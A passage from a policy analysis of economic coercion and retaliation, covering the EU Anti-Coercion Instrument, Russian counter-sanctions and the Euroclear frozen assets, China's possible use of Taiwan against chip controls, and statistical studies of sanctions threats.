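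China's behaviour is better evidence, and it counts against the claim that the instrument deters coercion. Beijing blocked Nexperia's exports almost two years after the instrument took effect. If Beijing took the instrument into account, it evidently did not expect a quick or painful response. At most, the instrument may have discouraged China from doing something worse.

The rival explanation is that EU governments fear escalation. GTPO argues that this fear stops them at the second step, the finding of coercion. The finding itself imposes no penalty on the other country, but governments are already thinking about the retaliation that countermeasures might bring. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) likewise concludes that the real constraint is political rather than technical. *Stable decoupling*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, says the threat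 of Chinese mineral restrictions loomed over every choice the EU faced on China that autumn.

A government might abstain out of indifference as well as fear. GTPO counted 27 publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest involved seven members, so a finding of coercion would have needed at least eight votes from governments that were not directly affected. Twelve member states do not appear in the data. Their governments might abstain because they are afraid or because the dispute doesn't concern them, and the result would be the same. The two motives are harder to tell apart when the target, like Lithuania, acted without consulting its partners.

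So far, the Anti-Coercion Instrument has not deterred short, targeted pressure on one country, and EU governments have preferred to negotiate whenever they could. Nobody has tested it against a long embargo on many members at once, which would give more governments a reason to vote for a response.

Several proposals would make an EU response more likely. In *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, Wolf recommends a defined set of countermeasures that exploit the coercing country's economic weaknesses. GTPO wants published indicators that would oblige the Commission to open an examination, and wants the Commission to make the finding of coercion itself. Member governments would still vote on countermeasures.

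France and Germany proposed a rapid-response tool in October 2026 that would go further, letting the Commission start countermeasures unless a qualified majority of governments voted to stop it. Thirteen abstentions, which can block action now, would have no effect, and a government afraid of retaliation would need to persuade at least 14 others to vote against the Commission. The Commission has also considered amending an existing trade enforcement regulation, though Bernd Lange, who chairs the Parliament's trade committee, cautioned that the EU designed it to enforce WTO rulings. The Commission plans to present a formal proposal on 9 December 2026.

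## Russia's counter-sanctions since 2022

EU governments have never agreed to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but they have repeatedly sanctioned Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They adopted their 21st package of sanctions in July 2026, and the European Commission proposed a 22nd in November. Russia retaliated by withholding exports, and its courts ordered a Belgian company to pay about €200 billion, but the sanctions continued. Fear of retaliation did help stop a plan to lend Russia's frozen money to Ukraine, which many European governments wanted.

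### Gas for Europe and gases for chipmakers

Russia's best-known reply was to cut most of its pipeline gas to Europe in 2022. In a December 2025 regulation, described in The Insider's *Russia's central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg* (2026), the EU attributed higher oil, gas and food prices and shortages of some goods to the war, without measuring how much Russia's retaliation added. The EU used this damage as a reason to keep Russian state money frozen, arguing that releasing it would help Russia continue the war and threaten more economic harm in Europe.

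Russia also restricted exports of noble gases, including neon, krypton and xenon. Chipmakers use neon in the lasers that print circuit patterns. Russia's industry ministry began requiring export licences for these gases on 2 June 2022 and dropped the requirement on 31 December, according to *Russian Federation*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures.

The fighting had already caused a neon shortage. Ukraine supplied about 70 per cent of the world's neon, and the Russian advance along the Black Sea forced at least two of Ukraine's three main producers to close, according to CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production*. SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* cites reports that neon prices in China quadrupled in the first two months of 2022 and rose tenfold in March. Those figures are uncertain because suppliers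 sell mostly through confidential contracts. But the rise came months before the licensing rule, so Russia's export limits can't have caused it.

Chipmakers also had stocks of noble gases. The EU's Joint Research Centre found that these would last between one and twelve months, with smaller companies most exposed. The gases are a by-product of the plants that separate air for steel mills, so steelmakers in other countries could start producing them. *Chipmakers brace for more trouble as Russia limits exports of rare gases* (2022), a CNN report published by WTOP, predicted that China would benefit because it had the largest and newest capacity. Intel and the equipment maker Applied Materials still expected tight supplies well into 2023. Russia had caused a shortage, mostly by invading Ukraine, its main competitor, but its export licences gave it much less power over chipmakers than China has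 over magnet users.

### More packages, with exceptions

The EU's 21st package put 218 more people and organisations under sanctions, the most in four years, according to Newsit's *Σε ποιους τομείς της ρωσικής οικονομίας στοχεύει το 21ο πακέτο κυρώσεων* (2026). It froze the assets of 94 Russian banks and other large financial institutions. It added 41 tankers to the list of ships that help Russia get around oil sanctions, bringing the total to 673.

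The package also froze the price cap on Russian oil at $41.10 a barrel until 15 July 2027. Since 2022 the EU and its partners have let their shippers and insurers handle Russian oil bound for countries such as India and China only if it sells below the cap. The cap normally rises with world prices, which had jumped after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, but the EU suspended the adjustment so that Russia would not profit from the crisis.

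However, some governments protected their own companies. European shipping firms, including Greek ones, won a one-year exemption that lets them keep carrying Russian liquefied natural gas to countries outside the EU. The Greek news site LiFO, drawing on the German agency dpa, reports that several governments obtained exemptions or softer terms by arguing that sanctions should not hurt the EU more than Russia.

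Such exemptions are weak evidence that Russian threats work. A shipowner barred from carrying Russian gas loses the business even if Moscow does not retaliate. In the earlier model, this loss is part of *C*, the direct cost of imposing a penalty, not *R*, the damage from retaliation. Governments can bargain over it because every EU member state has to approve a sanctions package. The Brussels Times' *Commission proposes to ban Russian veterans from entering the EU* reports that this rule also applies to the 22nd package.

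The proposal contains many measures that could be bargained over. According to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026), it would remove about 60 Russian banks from SWIFT and ban all tankers insured in Russia. European companies could no longer help Russia build, run or repair energy infrastructure, and EU nationals would have to leave the boards of companies in Russia. The Commission was still seeking to restrict new sectors after four years of Russian retaliation.

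### The frozen reserves at Euroclear

The EU has frozen about €210 billion that belongs to Russia's central bank. Nearly all of it is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds shares and bonds for banks and investors worldwide. Euroclear held €204 billion in Russian state assets at the end of September 2026. It looks after €46 trillion in total, more than twice the EU's annual output.

Euroclear cannot pay Russia the money due on these assets, so it invests the cash that builds up. These investments earned €3.6 billion in the first part of 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). Most of the income goes to the EU to support Ukraine, and Euroclear has paid over €8 billion since July 2024.

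Russia has imposed costs on Euroclear for its part in the sanctions. In December 2025 the company said it was fighting more than 100 legal claims in Russia. On 30 October 2026 it reported direct costs of €233 million for the year from sanctions and Russian countermeasures, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. It also reported €27 million in lost business income. The total of €260 million is about 7 per cent of what the frozen assets earned. According to Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, EU rules also let Euroclear use the blocked assets to offset anything Russia seizes inside Russia.

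Money from the penalty has therefore covered most of the losses caused by Russia's retaliation. Refusing to sell AI chips would bring in no money, so a government that wanted to compensate firms for Chinese retaliation would have to find it elsewhere.

### The decision to borrow in December 2025

By late 2025, Ukraine was expected to run out of money in the second quarter of 2026. The Commission proposed a "reparations loan" that would have given Ukraine the use of the frozen Russian cash at Euroclear. While Euroclear holds the cash, it can return it whenever the EU lifts the freeze. If the cash went to Ukraine, Euroclear would still owe it to Russia's central bank, and someone would have to supply the money if a court or a peace agreement required repayment.

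Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, led the opposition to the plan because of the risks to financial stability and of legal action. Vladimir Putin called the plan "robbery" and warned of severe consequences for those responsible (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Court Holds Preliminary Hearing in Central Bank Lawsuit Against Euroclear*, 2026). On 12 December Russia's central bank announced that it would sue Euroclear in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles, roughly the value of the frozen assets plus the returns it said it had lost on them.

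EU leaders met six days later, and 25 of the 27 backed a text promising Ukraine a €90 billion loan for 2026 and 2027 (European Council, 2025). The EU would borrow the money on the capital markets and guarantee it through its budget. The guarantee would cost the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia nothing. Ukraine must repay the loan only once it receives reparations from Russia. The leaders also asked for more work on the reparations loan and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay the €90 billion.

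Reuters' *Ukraine welcomes EUR90bn EU loan despite lack of deal on Russian assets* (2025) reports Putin's claim that the EU backed away from the plan because it would have faced serious repercussions. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but AP's *Moscow court orders Euroclear to pay compensation to Russia's central bank* (2026) similarly reports that the EU set the plan aside after failing to convince Belgium that it would be protected from Russian retaliation.

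Besides retaliation, Belgium worried about Euroclear's business, which depends on foreign governments and investors believing that their assets are safe there. Some might have left even if Russia had done nothing. Borrowing also let the EU pay Ukraine without settling the argument. If the EU had been unable to borrow, other governments might have offered Belgium stronger guarantees or put it under much more pressure.

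Still, the threat was far more effective because the risk was unevenly distributed. If Russia collected 5 per cent of a €200 billion claim, the €10 billion loss would exceed everything Euroclear has so far paid the EU from the assets' earnings. An equal split among 27 governments would cost each about €370 million, but if Belgium had to cover the loss, the whole amount would come from one national budget. Belgium wanted the other governments to commit to sharing any loss before anyone knew its size, and they did not give it enough assurance.

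The threat did not get Russia its money back. In the same week as the lawsuit, the EU made the freeze harder to end. Until then, all member states had to agree to renew it every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have released the assets with a veto. One government can no longer end the freeze alone, though reports differ on the new rule. Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court* (2026) describes the assets as blocked until a qualified majority votes to free them. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU's Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026), the freeze is renewed by qualified majority every six months.

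Russia thus kept its assets from being spent, and EU taxpayers took on the interest on the EU's borrowing, which the plan would have spared them.

### A €200 billion judgment

| Date | Legal step |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Russia's central bank announces its suit against Euroclear in Moscow |
| 27 February 2026 | It challenges the longer freeze at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg |
| May 2026 | The Moscow court awards it the full claim |
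| June 2026 | Belgian media report that Euroclear has sued in Belgium to block the award |
| 23 July 2026 | The EU lets its courts forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU |
| 17 September 2026 | The central bank challenges an EU regulation that stops it collecting the award |
| 22 October 2026 | A third Moscow court upholds the award |
| November 2026 | The central bank asks a Brussels court to have Euroclear's documents seized |

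The Moscow courts heard the case behind closed doors at the central bank's request, and Euroclear's lawyers said the company had not received a fair trial. The first court ordered immediate enforcement, according to Kommersant's *Суд отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд по иску ЦБ* (2026). But most of what Euroclear holds is outside Russia. Lawyers told Reuters that Russia might try to seize Euroclear's assets in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan, where judges could recognise the Moscow ruling.

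The July rule was meant to block that route, as the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) explains. A European court can now order the central bank not to try to enforce its award abroad. The order would not bind a judge in Dubai or Shanghai, and the central bank has little reason to obey it while the EU holds its money. Chinese and Dutch courts have reached a similar deadlock over Nexperia.

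The central bank argues in Luxembourg that the freeze violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity that international law gives state assets. It also says that EU governments should have decided on it unanimously. The court has allowed 12 member states and the Commission to take part in the case, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

The request for documents concerns the July rule. According to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*, the bank's lawyers told the Brussels court that "miraculous changes" had appeared in an EU regulation after they raised certain legal points. They suspect that Euroclear helped write the changes. They want a penalty of €500,000 for each day Euroclear delays, up to €10 million. The court will hear arguments in February and March 2027. Even if the bank loses, Euroclear will have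 had to defend itself in a second country.

### Attempts to reopen the question

In September 2026 the Commission again considered using the frozen Russian assets. One option was a new entity to hold the money in place of Euroclear, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Belgium again resisted. Hugo Dixon, who campaigns for the transfer, has drafted a regulation that would guarantee reimbursement of any "loss, cost, or expense" it causes, including losses from Russian retaliation.

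Dixon's draft leaves open where the money would come from, and he told the Kyiv Independent that the EU would decide on funding if and when it had to pay. Edwin De Pauw, a managing director at Euroclear, told the European Parliament on 19 November that the company needed "enforceable and timely payment arrangements" and had seen no viable proposal (Kyiv Independent, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*, 2026). De Pauw has reason to exaggerate the danger, since Euroclear would rather not take part. But a promise with no agreed funding would leave the company depending on a later vote, possibly during a crisis.

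The Commission has meanwhile gone back to borrowing, and on 18 November it proposed another €45 billion loan for 2027. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, told a conference in Kyiv that adding the Russian assets to talks on the EU's 2028–2034 budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). Senior officials said using the assets would appear on their list of options, but "at the bottom".

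By 5 November the EU had paid out €19.8 billion of the first loan, according to Fakti's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*. The assets remain frozen, and Dombrovskis expects governments to decide their final use in peace talks.

### How far the comparison with China goes

The EU has sanctioned Russia because of an open war on its own border, and governments could point to that war to explain higher energy bills to voters. In the earlier model, the benefit of punishing, *B*, was therefore very high. Few European voters would feel threatened by chip tampering, even if they believed the evidence, so retaliation that didn't stop the EU from sanctioning Russia could be enough to stop it from imposing a penalty over chips.

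China's exports are also harder to replace than Russia's. Europe replaced most of its Russian energy imports faster than new refineries are likely to replace Chinese rare earths. Chipmakers that lost Russian gases could buy from China, but magnet users have no comparable alternative to Chinese supply.

Russia and China are more alike in how they can punish a company for carrying out another government's penalty. Wingtech's suit in Dongguan resembles the Russian central bank's suit in Moscow, though the sum is far smaller. China would probably find such judgments easier to collect, because many more foreign companies have factories, bank accounts and customers there than had them within Russia's reach in 2026.

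Belgium accepted the freeze on Russian assets, whose costs Euroclear could cover from the assets' earnings, but blocked a further step that could have left Belgium with an unlimited bill. A Dutch minister asked to stop ASML from servicing machines in China would be in a similar position.

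## Taiwan as a means of pressure against chip controls

Nobody could replace Taiwan's chip factories as quickly as Europe replaced Russian energy, and China has never renounced using force to take the island. If Beijing responded to a penalty for tampering by threatening Taiwan, it would threaten the source of the chips the penalty withheld.

### The factories behind the penalty

TSMC makes chips for Apple and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia and AMD. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* puts Taiwan's share of the world's logic chips of 10 nanometres or smaller at 92 per cent, and its share of all chip fabrication at about 55 per cent. Many industries outside computing also need chips. According to a 2024 Bloomberg analysis in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, industries that use chips as direct inputs produce 5.6 per cent of the world's value added, or nearly $6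 trillion.

To punish a state by cutting it off from AI chips, the United States would need Taiwan's TSMC to refuse that state's orders and keep supplying everyone else. If TSMC's factories stopped, Nvidia would soon have few chips to sell to anyone, so denying them to one state would be a weaker penalty.

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan's factories. TSMC is building $165 billion of factories in Arizona, and a trade deal commits Taiwanese firms to more than $500 billion of chip investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. But the plants will take years, and Taiwanese law requires the newest production processes to stay on the island, so a president considering a penalty in 2027 would still need Taiwan's factories.

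Taiwan's government would also have to weigh its own safety before helping. American law obliges the United States to help Taiwan defend itself, but it does not say whether it would fight. *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026) reports that in polls over the past five years, about half of Taiwanese expected American troops to come if China invaded.

### Trade measures and exercises

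China's mildest options are economic. The mainland accounts for about a quarter of Taiwan's nearly $1 trillion of annual trade, according to the Stimson Center. Beijing can ban Taiwanese goods, investigate Taiwanese firms with mainland factories or deny them dual-use supplies.

If Washington responded, American exporters could lose sales too. *Retaliation and Resilience* (Wright, Kratz and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council and the research company Rhodium Group, examines two levels of economic conflict over Taiwan. In the moderate case, only the United States and China restrict trade, and neither uses force. More than $79 billion of American exports to China, including cars and tourism, would be at risk.

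In the severe case, the G7 group of large democracies imposes sanctions together and China retaliates. About $358 billion of G7 goods exports and at least $460 billion of direct investment would then be at risk. The G7 also buys more than $477 billion of Chinese goods that Beijing could withhold. These figures measure the trade and investment that governments could disrupt, and the final loss could be smaller. An earlier report from the same two organisations, which the Atlantic Council (2023) summarised, estimated that severe G7 sanctions could disrupt over $3 trillion in trade and financial flows.

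Wright and colleagues doubted that China would match sanctions one for one, because more than 100 million Chinese jobs depend on foreign demand, nearly 45 million of them on demand from the G7. They expected China to choose restrictions that would hurt its opponents more than itself, on goods such as rare earths, graphite and drug ingredients, and to spare some G7 members to divide the group. China restricted rare earths a year later, though in a dispute over tariffs. The study assumes a crisis over Taiwan, in which both sides would accept more damage than they would over tampering.

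China gives up little by holding military exercises, by comparison. In December 2025 it moved army, navy, air force and artillery units into five zones around Taiwan for an exercise called Justice Mission 2025, which practised blockading key ports, according to The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025). Such drills put ships and aircraft in place for a real blockade, and holding them often makes it harder to tell when China is preparing for one.

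A Chinese military exercise near Taiwan could do economic damage without stopping any ships. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that if investors thought a conflict was imminent, the market reaction would far exceed the effect of financial sanctions, at least in the near term. China's own markets would fall too, so Beijing could not be sure of hurting its opponents more than itself.

### Quarantine, blockade and war

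In a quarantine, China's coast guard would police shipping to Taiwan, inspecting ships and turning some back. Beijing could call this customs enforcement and let most trade continue. A blockade uses military force to close the ports, and international law treats it as an act of war. China's Justice Mission 2025 drill rehearsed parts of both. The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025) describes a coast guard cordon that crossed both entrances to the Taiwan Strait and ran around the east of the island.

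In a quarantine, Washington would have to either accept the inspections, which would concede some Chinese authority over Taiwan's trade, or send warships to escort merchant vessels. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* uses a quarantine as its example of a minor conflict. In its scenario, the quarantine lasts several weeks and American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident. A collision or a nervous captain's mistake could lead to a larger conflict.

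The best-known cost estimates are for blockades and wars, because the cost of a quarantine depends on how many ships the coast guard stops and for how long. Finished chips usually leave Taiwan by air, so inspections at sea would affect chip factories mainly by delaying fuel and chemicals. CSIS thinks damage to production and trade would match the losses in financial markets only in a blockade, combat or something similarly disruptive.

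Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any foreign response or knock-on effects. The Stimson Center cites another Rhodium estimate, which Rhodium considers conservative, that industries relying on Taiwan's chips, such as carmakers and smartphone makers, would lose about $1.6 trillion over a year. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a blockade at $5 trillion and of a war at $10 trillion, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024).

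Bloomberg's blockade figure is more than double Rhodium's partly because Rhodium added up the activity that a blockade would interrupt. Bloomberg instead modelled the fall in world output from lost chips, trade barriers and financial shocks, as The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* explains. Bloomberg used 2018 trade data to estimate the supply-chain losses, before the boom in AI data centres, so it may have understated the world's dependence on TSMC's newest chips.

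In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics raised its estimate of the first-year cost of a war between the United States and China to $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent of world output. Taiwan would lose 40 per cent of its output, South Korea 23 per cent, China 11 per cent and the United States 6.6 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

For an American economy of about $30 trillion, 6.6 per cent is roughly $2 trillion. If a penalty raised the chance of such a war by one in a thousand, the expected loss to the United States would be $2 billion. At one in a hundred it would be $20 billion, about eight times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Washington might therefore hold back from the penalty even if it thought an attack very unlikely. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance"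 works in this way.

China would also lose about $2 trillion, or 11 per cent of its output, which is a larger share than the United States would lose. On these figures, neither government could escalate over Taiwan with smaller losses in dollar terms than the other, and the outcome would depend on which cared more about the island, probably Beijing.

### What set off the pressure of 2025 and 2026

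Even if China could use Taiwan to answer chip controls, it may not be doing so. Most of its recent military pressure followed political statements or arms sales. The Irish Times links the April 2025 drill to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, calling mainland China a hostile force and introducing tougher security measures. The Justice Mission drill began less than two weeks after Washington announced an $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan, and during Beijing's dispute with Japan. A Chinese military spokesman called it a warning to separatists and "external interference". Beijing also imposed sanctions on 20 American arms manufacturers.

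The United States was loosening its chip controls that month. Trump had just announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, so the exercise is hard to explain as a response to the controls.

Taiwan's own chip controls are a better test. In June 2025 Taipei put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on a list of organisations to which Taiwanese firms may export only with government permission. On 9 July China's commerce ministry added eight Taiwanese organisations to its export control list, cutting them off from Chinese dual-use goods. This may not have been retaliation for the chip controls. The eight were military suppliers, the ministry accused them of helping Taiwanese separatists, and Taiwan began its largest annual military exercise the same day. The listing also came about a month after Taipei's move, whereas China had answered most foreign chip restrictions within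 three days.

In early November 2026 China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels around Taiwan and across the western Pacific without announcing an exercise. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the deployment was larger than the Justice Mission exercise and included simulated attacks on cities (*China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan*, 2026). The official thought China wanted to pressure Taiwan and other governments before that month's international meetings. Beijing said its aircraft carrier's participation was routine.

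The deployment came before Washington's remote-access rule of 16 November, so it cannot have been a response to the rule. It might have been a warning against new restrictions, since Chinese officials were raising the subject with Washington at about that time. But the number of ships had already fallen to around 70 by 13 November. Beijing never announced the exercise or gave a reason for it, so outsiders can't rule out that it was a warning.

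China could have used Taiwan to press against the remote-access rule when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after it took effect. Xi warned that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" over Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). This was no harsher than his warning of "clashes and even conflicts" in May, when Washington had been loosening its chip policy. Taiwan's defence ministry reported a single Chinese sortie around the island between 18 and 19 November, though Beijing also had reasons to keep things calm while hosting a summit.

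Analysts who tried to predict China's response to the rule looked to minerals. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing could have announced its extension of the mineral suspension early to send Trump a message. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times he thought export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything "other than maybe Taiwan". He was ranking two grievances, not saying that Beijing uses one to settle the other.

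China has mostly retaliated in the same area as the action it objects to, answering chip controls with limits on mineral exports, and arms sales with military exercises and sanctions on arms makers. Many of the 46 American firms it barred from government purchasing in June 2026 had already faced sanctions over arms sales to Taiwan, according to Indian Defense News' *China Retaliates Against US Sanctions With Export Controls On American Defence Firms*, but China imposed that ban in response to a Pentagon blacklist. Beijing may also have a reason to keep Taiwan out of the chip dispute. It describes the island as a question of sovereignty, and offering to ease pressure there in return for chips would make its claim look negotiable.

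The best evidence that China links Taiwan to chip controls is economic. China's mineral rules of October 2025, probably a reply to chip controls, would have given its officials a say over TSMC's supplies. Beijing was evidently willing to threaten Taiwan's chip industry in a dispute with Washington. However, the rules applied to chipmakers everywhere, and nothing suggests Beijing considered naval action.

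### An arms sale as a bargaining chip

Washington has done more than Beijing to make Taiwan part of wider bargaining. Congress approved a $14 billion package of missiles and air defences for Taiwan in January 2026, but Trump must also approve it. In a February call, Xi reportedly warned Trump against further arms deliveries (Mint, *Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing*). After their summit in May, Trump called the package a "very good negotiating chip" with China. He also said he and Xi had discussed arms sales, despite a 1982 American commitment not to consult Beijing about them.

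Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that the Taiwan arms sale was under review and that "paused" was the wrong word, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not 'paused'* (2026). *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026) reports that in September Beijing was believed to have threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if the sale went through. The visit took place, and Trump still had not approved the sale by the Shenzhen summit.

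Beijing seems to have delayed the package for most of a year, though Trump might have held the sale back anyway, because he wanted something to trade and said that his priority was to avoid a war. Either way, China got the delay without giving up minerals or risking a fight at sea. Beijing would also like Trump to say that he opposes Taiwan's independence, as Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains, but according to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, he kept to Washington's usual wording, that the United States does not support it.

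A tampering case could easily become part of this bargaining. Beijing might offer a quieter Taiwan Strait, or a summit, in return for a milder penalty, and a president who already regards arms for Taiwan as something to trade might consider it. Washington could also approve the arms sale as part of the penalty. Disputes over chips alone have not given China a reason to hold military exercises, but the arms sale would.

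Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, did not expect a decision on the package until at least mid-December, possibly after the G20 summit in Florida, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*. He also expected Washington to tighten chip exports further. Trump may therefore face both decisions around the time the trade truce is due to expire.

### Does dependence on chips protect Taiwan?

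Analysts and Taiwanese officials speak of a "silicon shield". This usually means that other countries have a reason to defend Taiwan because they need its chips. In another version, the shield deters China itself, because Chinese companies also need the chips and China could not expect to take the factories intact. TSMC relies on foreign machines, software and materials, which an occupied plant would soon lose.

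Chip controls may weaken the second kind of protection. Washington's 2024 order to TSMC and Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC have already reduced Chinese access to the island's advanced chips, so China would lose less if the factories there closed. Controls could also make a war that cut off Taiwan's chips hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones, who would still have domestic suppliers. Beijing might then see a blockade as a way to catch up. A complete cut-off in response to tampering would strengthen both arguments.

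Bloomberg's figures fit this account. In 2024 it estimated that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 16.7 per cent, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict*. Its 2026 estimate was 11 per cent. The estimated loss for Taiwan stayed at 40 per cent, and the loss for the world hardly changed. But Bloomberg may have altered its assumptions about sanctions or trade between the two reports, so the lower figure for China doesn't show that it needs Taiwan's chips less.

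One reply is that losing Taiwanese chips is only part of what deters China from going to war over Taiwan. Suppose a war would do China 100 units of harm, with 20 coming from the loss of Taiwanese chips and the other 80 from sanctions, closed shipping lanes, lost export jobs and the fighting. If controls have already cut off a quarter of the chip supply, the war would still do 95 units of harm. China also still buys many ordinary Taiwanese chips that the controls do not cover.

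A blockade of Taiwan would help China catch up less than it first appears. It would stop American companies from adding new chips, but they could keep using the ones they have, which far outnumber those of their Chinese rivals. China would narrow the gap only as fast as its own factories could make chips, and those factories would probably lose whatever foreign equipment and servicing they still receive.

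Beijing is also reducing its dependence on Taiwanese chips by choice, as its limits on H200 imports showed. Even if Washington lifted every control, China would probably keep replacing those chips, and its dependence would restrain it less. Supporters of controls can also argue that slowing China's military use of AI makes an attack less likely to succeed, which may deter Beijing more than the loss of processors.

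These arguments do not establish how much weight Chinese leaders give to economic loss. USIP considers it unclear how much Xi would sacrifice to change Taiwan's status. Iran kept its own tankers sailing when it closed the Strait of Hormuz, but China has no obvious way to keep Taiwan's factories producing for it during a blockade.

The silicon shield usually refers to the idea that countries that need Taiwan's chips have a reason to defend the island. These countries also have a reason to avoid any dispute that might interrupt supply, including one over a penalty for tampering. New factories in Arizona would make the United States less vulnerable to an interruption and so freer to punish China. They would also give it less reason to defend Taiwan, so Taiwan's government may be reluctant to let the newest chip production leave the island.

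## Statistical studies of retaliation and abandoned sanctions

Famous disputes can give a misleading picture of how sanctions usually work. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi explain in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (2014) that most early research looked at single cases that were prominent because they had dragged on without success, so scholars concluded that sanctions did not work. Researchers have since collected hundreds of cases, which give a better idea of how often governments carry out their threats and how often targets retaliate. But these collections omit almost all penalties that governments privately considered and dropped.

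### Threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi compiled the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. They searched newspaper indexes and news archives for words such as "embargo" and "export controls", and wrote a summary of each likely case. Coders used the summaries to record who made the threat, what they demanded and how the dispute ended. The dataset has 1,412 cases, and the United States was the main country threatening or imposing sanctions (the sender) in about 48 per cent of them. Nearly half the cases were purely trade disputes.

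Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases, or 60 per cent, and only made threats in the rest. The 60 per cent is not the rate at which senders carry out threats, because some sanctions came without a recorded threat and some threats worked. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) covers 625 threats for which TIES had enough information. Targets gave in, at least partly, to 134 of them. Senders imposed sanctions after 285 of the 491 threats that failed, or 58 per cent.

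Senders therefore backed down in at most the remaining 42 per cent of disputes, and the true figure is lower because some of those disputes ended in a negotiated settlement. TIES also does not record why a sender dropped a threat. The coders treated a threat as over if the news did not mention it for a year, whether the sender was afraid, had lost interest or had settled quietly.

The success rate of sanctions depends on what counts as success and on how the 388 cases with no known outcome are counted, some of which were still going on.

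| What counts as success | Number | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The same, plus negotiated settlements | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender gets more of what it wanted than the target does | 454 | 32% | 44% |

If a target would rather concede than suffer sanctions, it should concede when it hears the threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, therefore expected most successes to come before sanctions were imposed. Morgan and colleagues found that 262 of the 576 successes in the table's second row, or 45 per cent, came at that stage. In Morgan and Kobayashi's smaller sample, which leaves out settlements and sanctions without a recorded threat, the share was 59 per cent. Drezner's prediction holds only in the smaller sample, but in both samples threats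 alone produced a large share of the successes. A government might therefore avoid the losses from imposing a penalty for tampering if the target believed its threat.

TIES has two limits that matter for chips. It ends in 2005, before China had its present economic weight or its export-control law. Morgan and colleagues thought the use of sanctions might have peaked in the 1990s, but Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, describe a "remarkable increase" over the past quarter century. TIES also includes only restrictions meant to change the target's policy, so chip controls that aim only to slow China down would not count, though a penalty demanding an end to tampering would. CNAS's *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), a study of American economic pressure by a Washington think tank, covers technology denial in a separate chapter from sanctions and trade coercion.

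### Whether dependence makes a sender back down

If fear of retaliation prevents penalties, senders that depend heavily on a target should carry out fewer of their threats against it. Morgan and Kobayashi measured dependence as the sender's trade with the target divided by the sender's GDP. Among 369 failed threats with complete data, more dependent senders imposed sanctions slightly less often, but the margin of error included zero. Senders were also more likely to threaten countries they traded with heavily, perhaps because trading partners have more disputes.

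This is weak evidence that dependence doesn't matter, because a share of GDP is a poor measure of chokepoints. China's total rare-earth exports in 2024 equalled about 0.01 per cent of the American economy, so by this measure the United States would hardly have depended on them.

Peterson (2020), in *Reconsidering economic leverage and vulnerability*, studied each state's place in the trade network. A state is vulnerable if its trade is worth little to partners that have many other connections, and it has leverage if its trade is worth a lot to partners that have few. Peterson found that vulnerable states gave in to sanctions more often and that states with leverage made more threats. The measure accounts for whether partners have alternatives in general, but it is based on the value of trade, so it could also miss a cheap metal that only one country refines.

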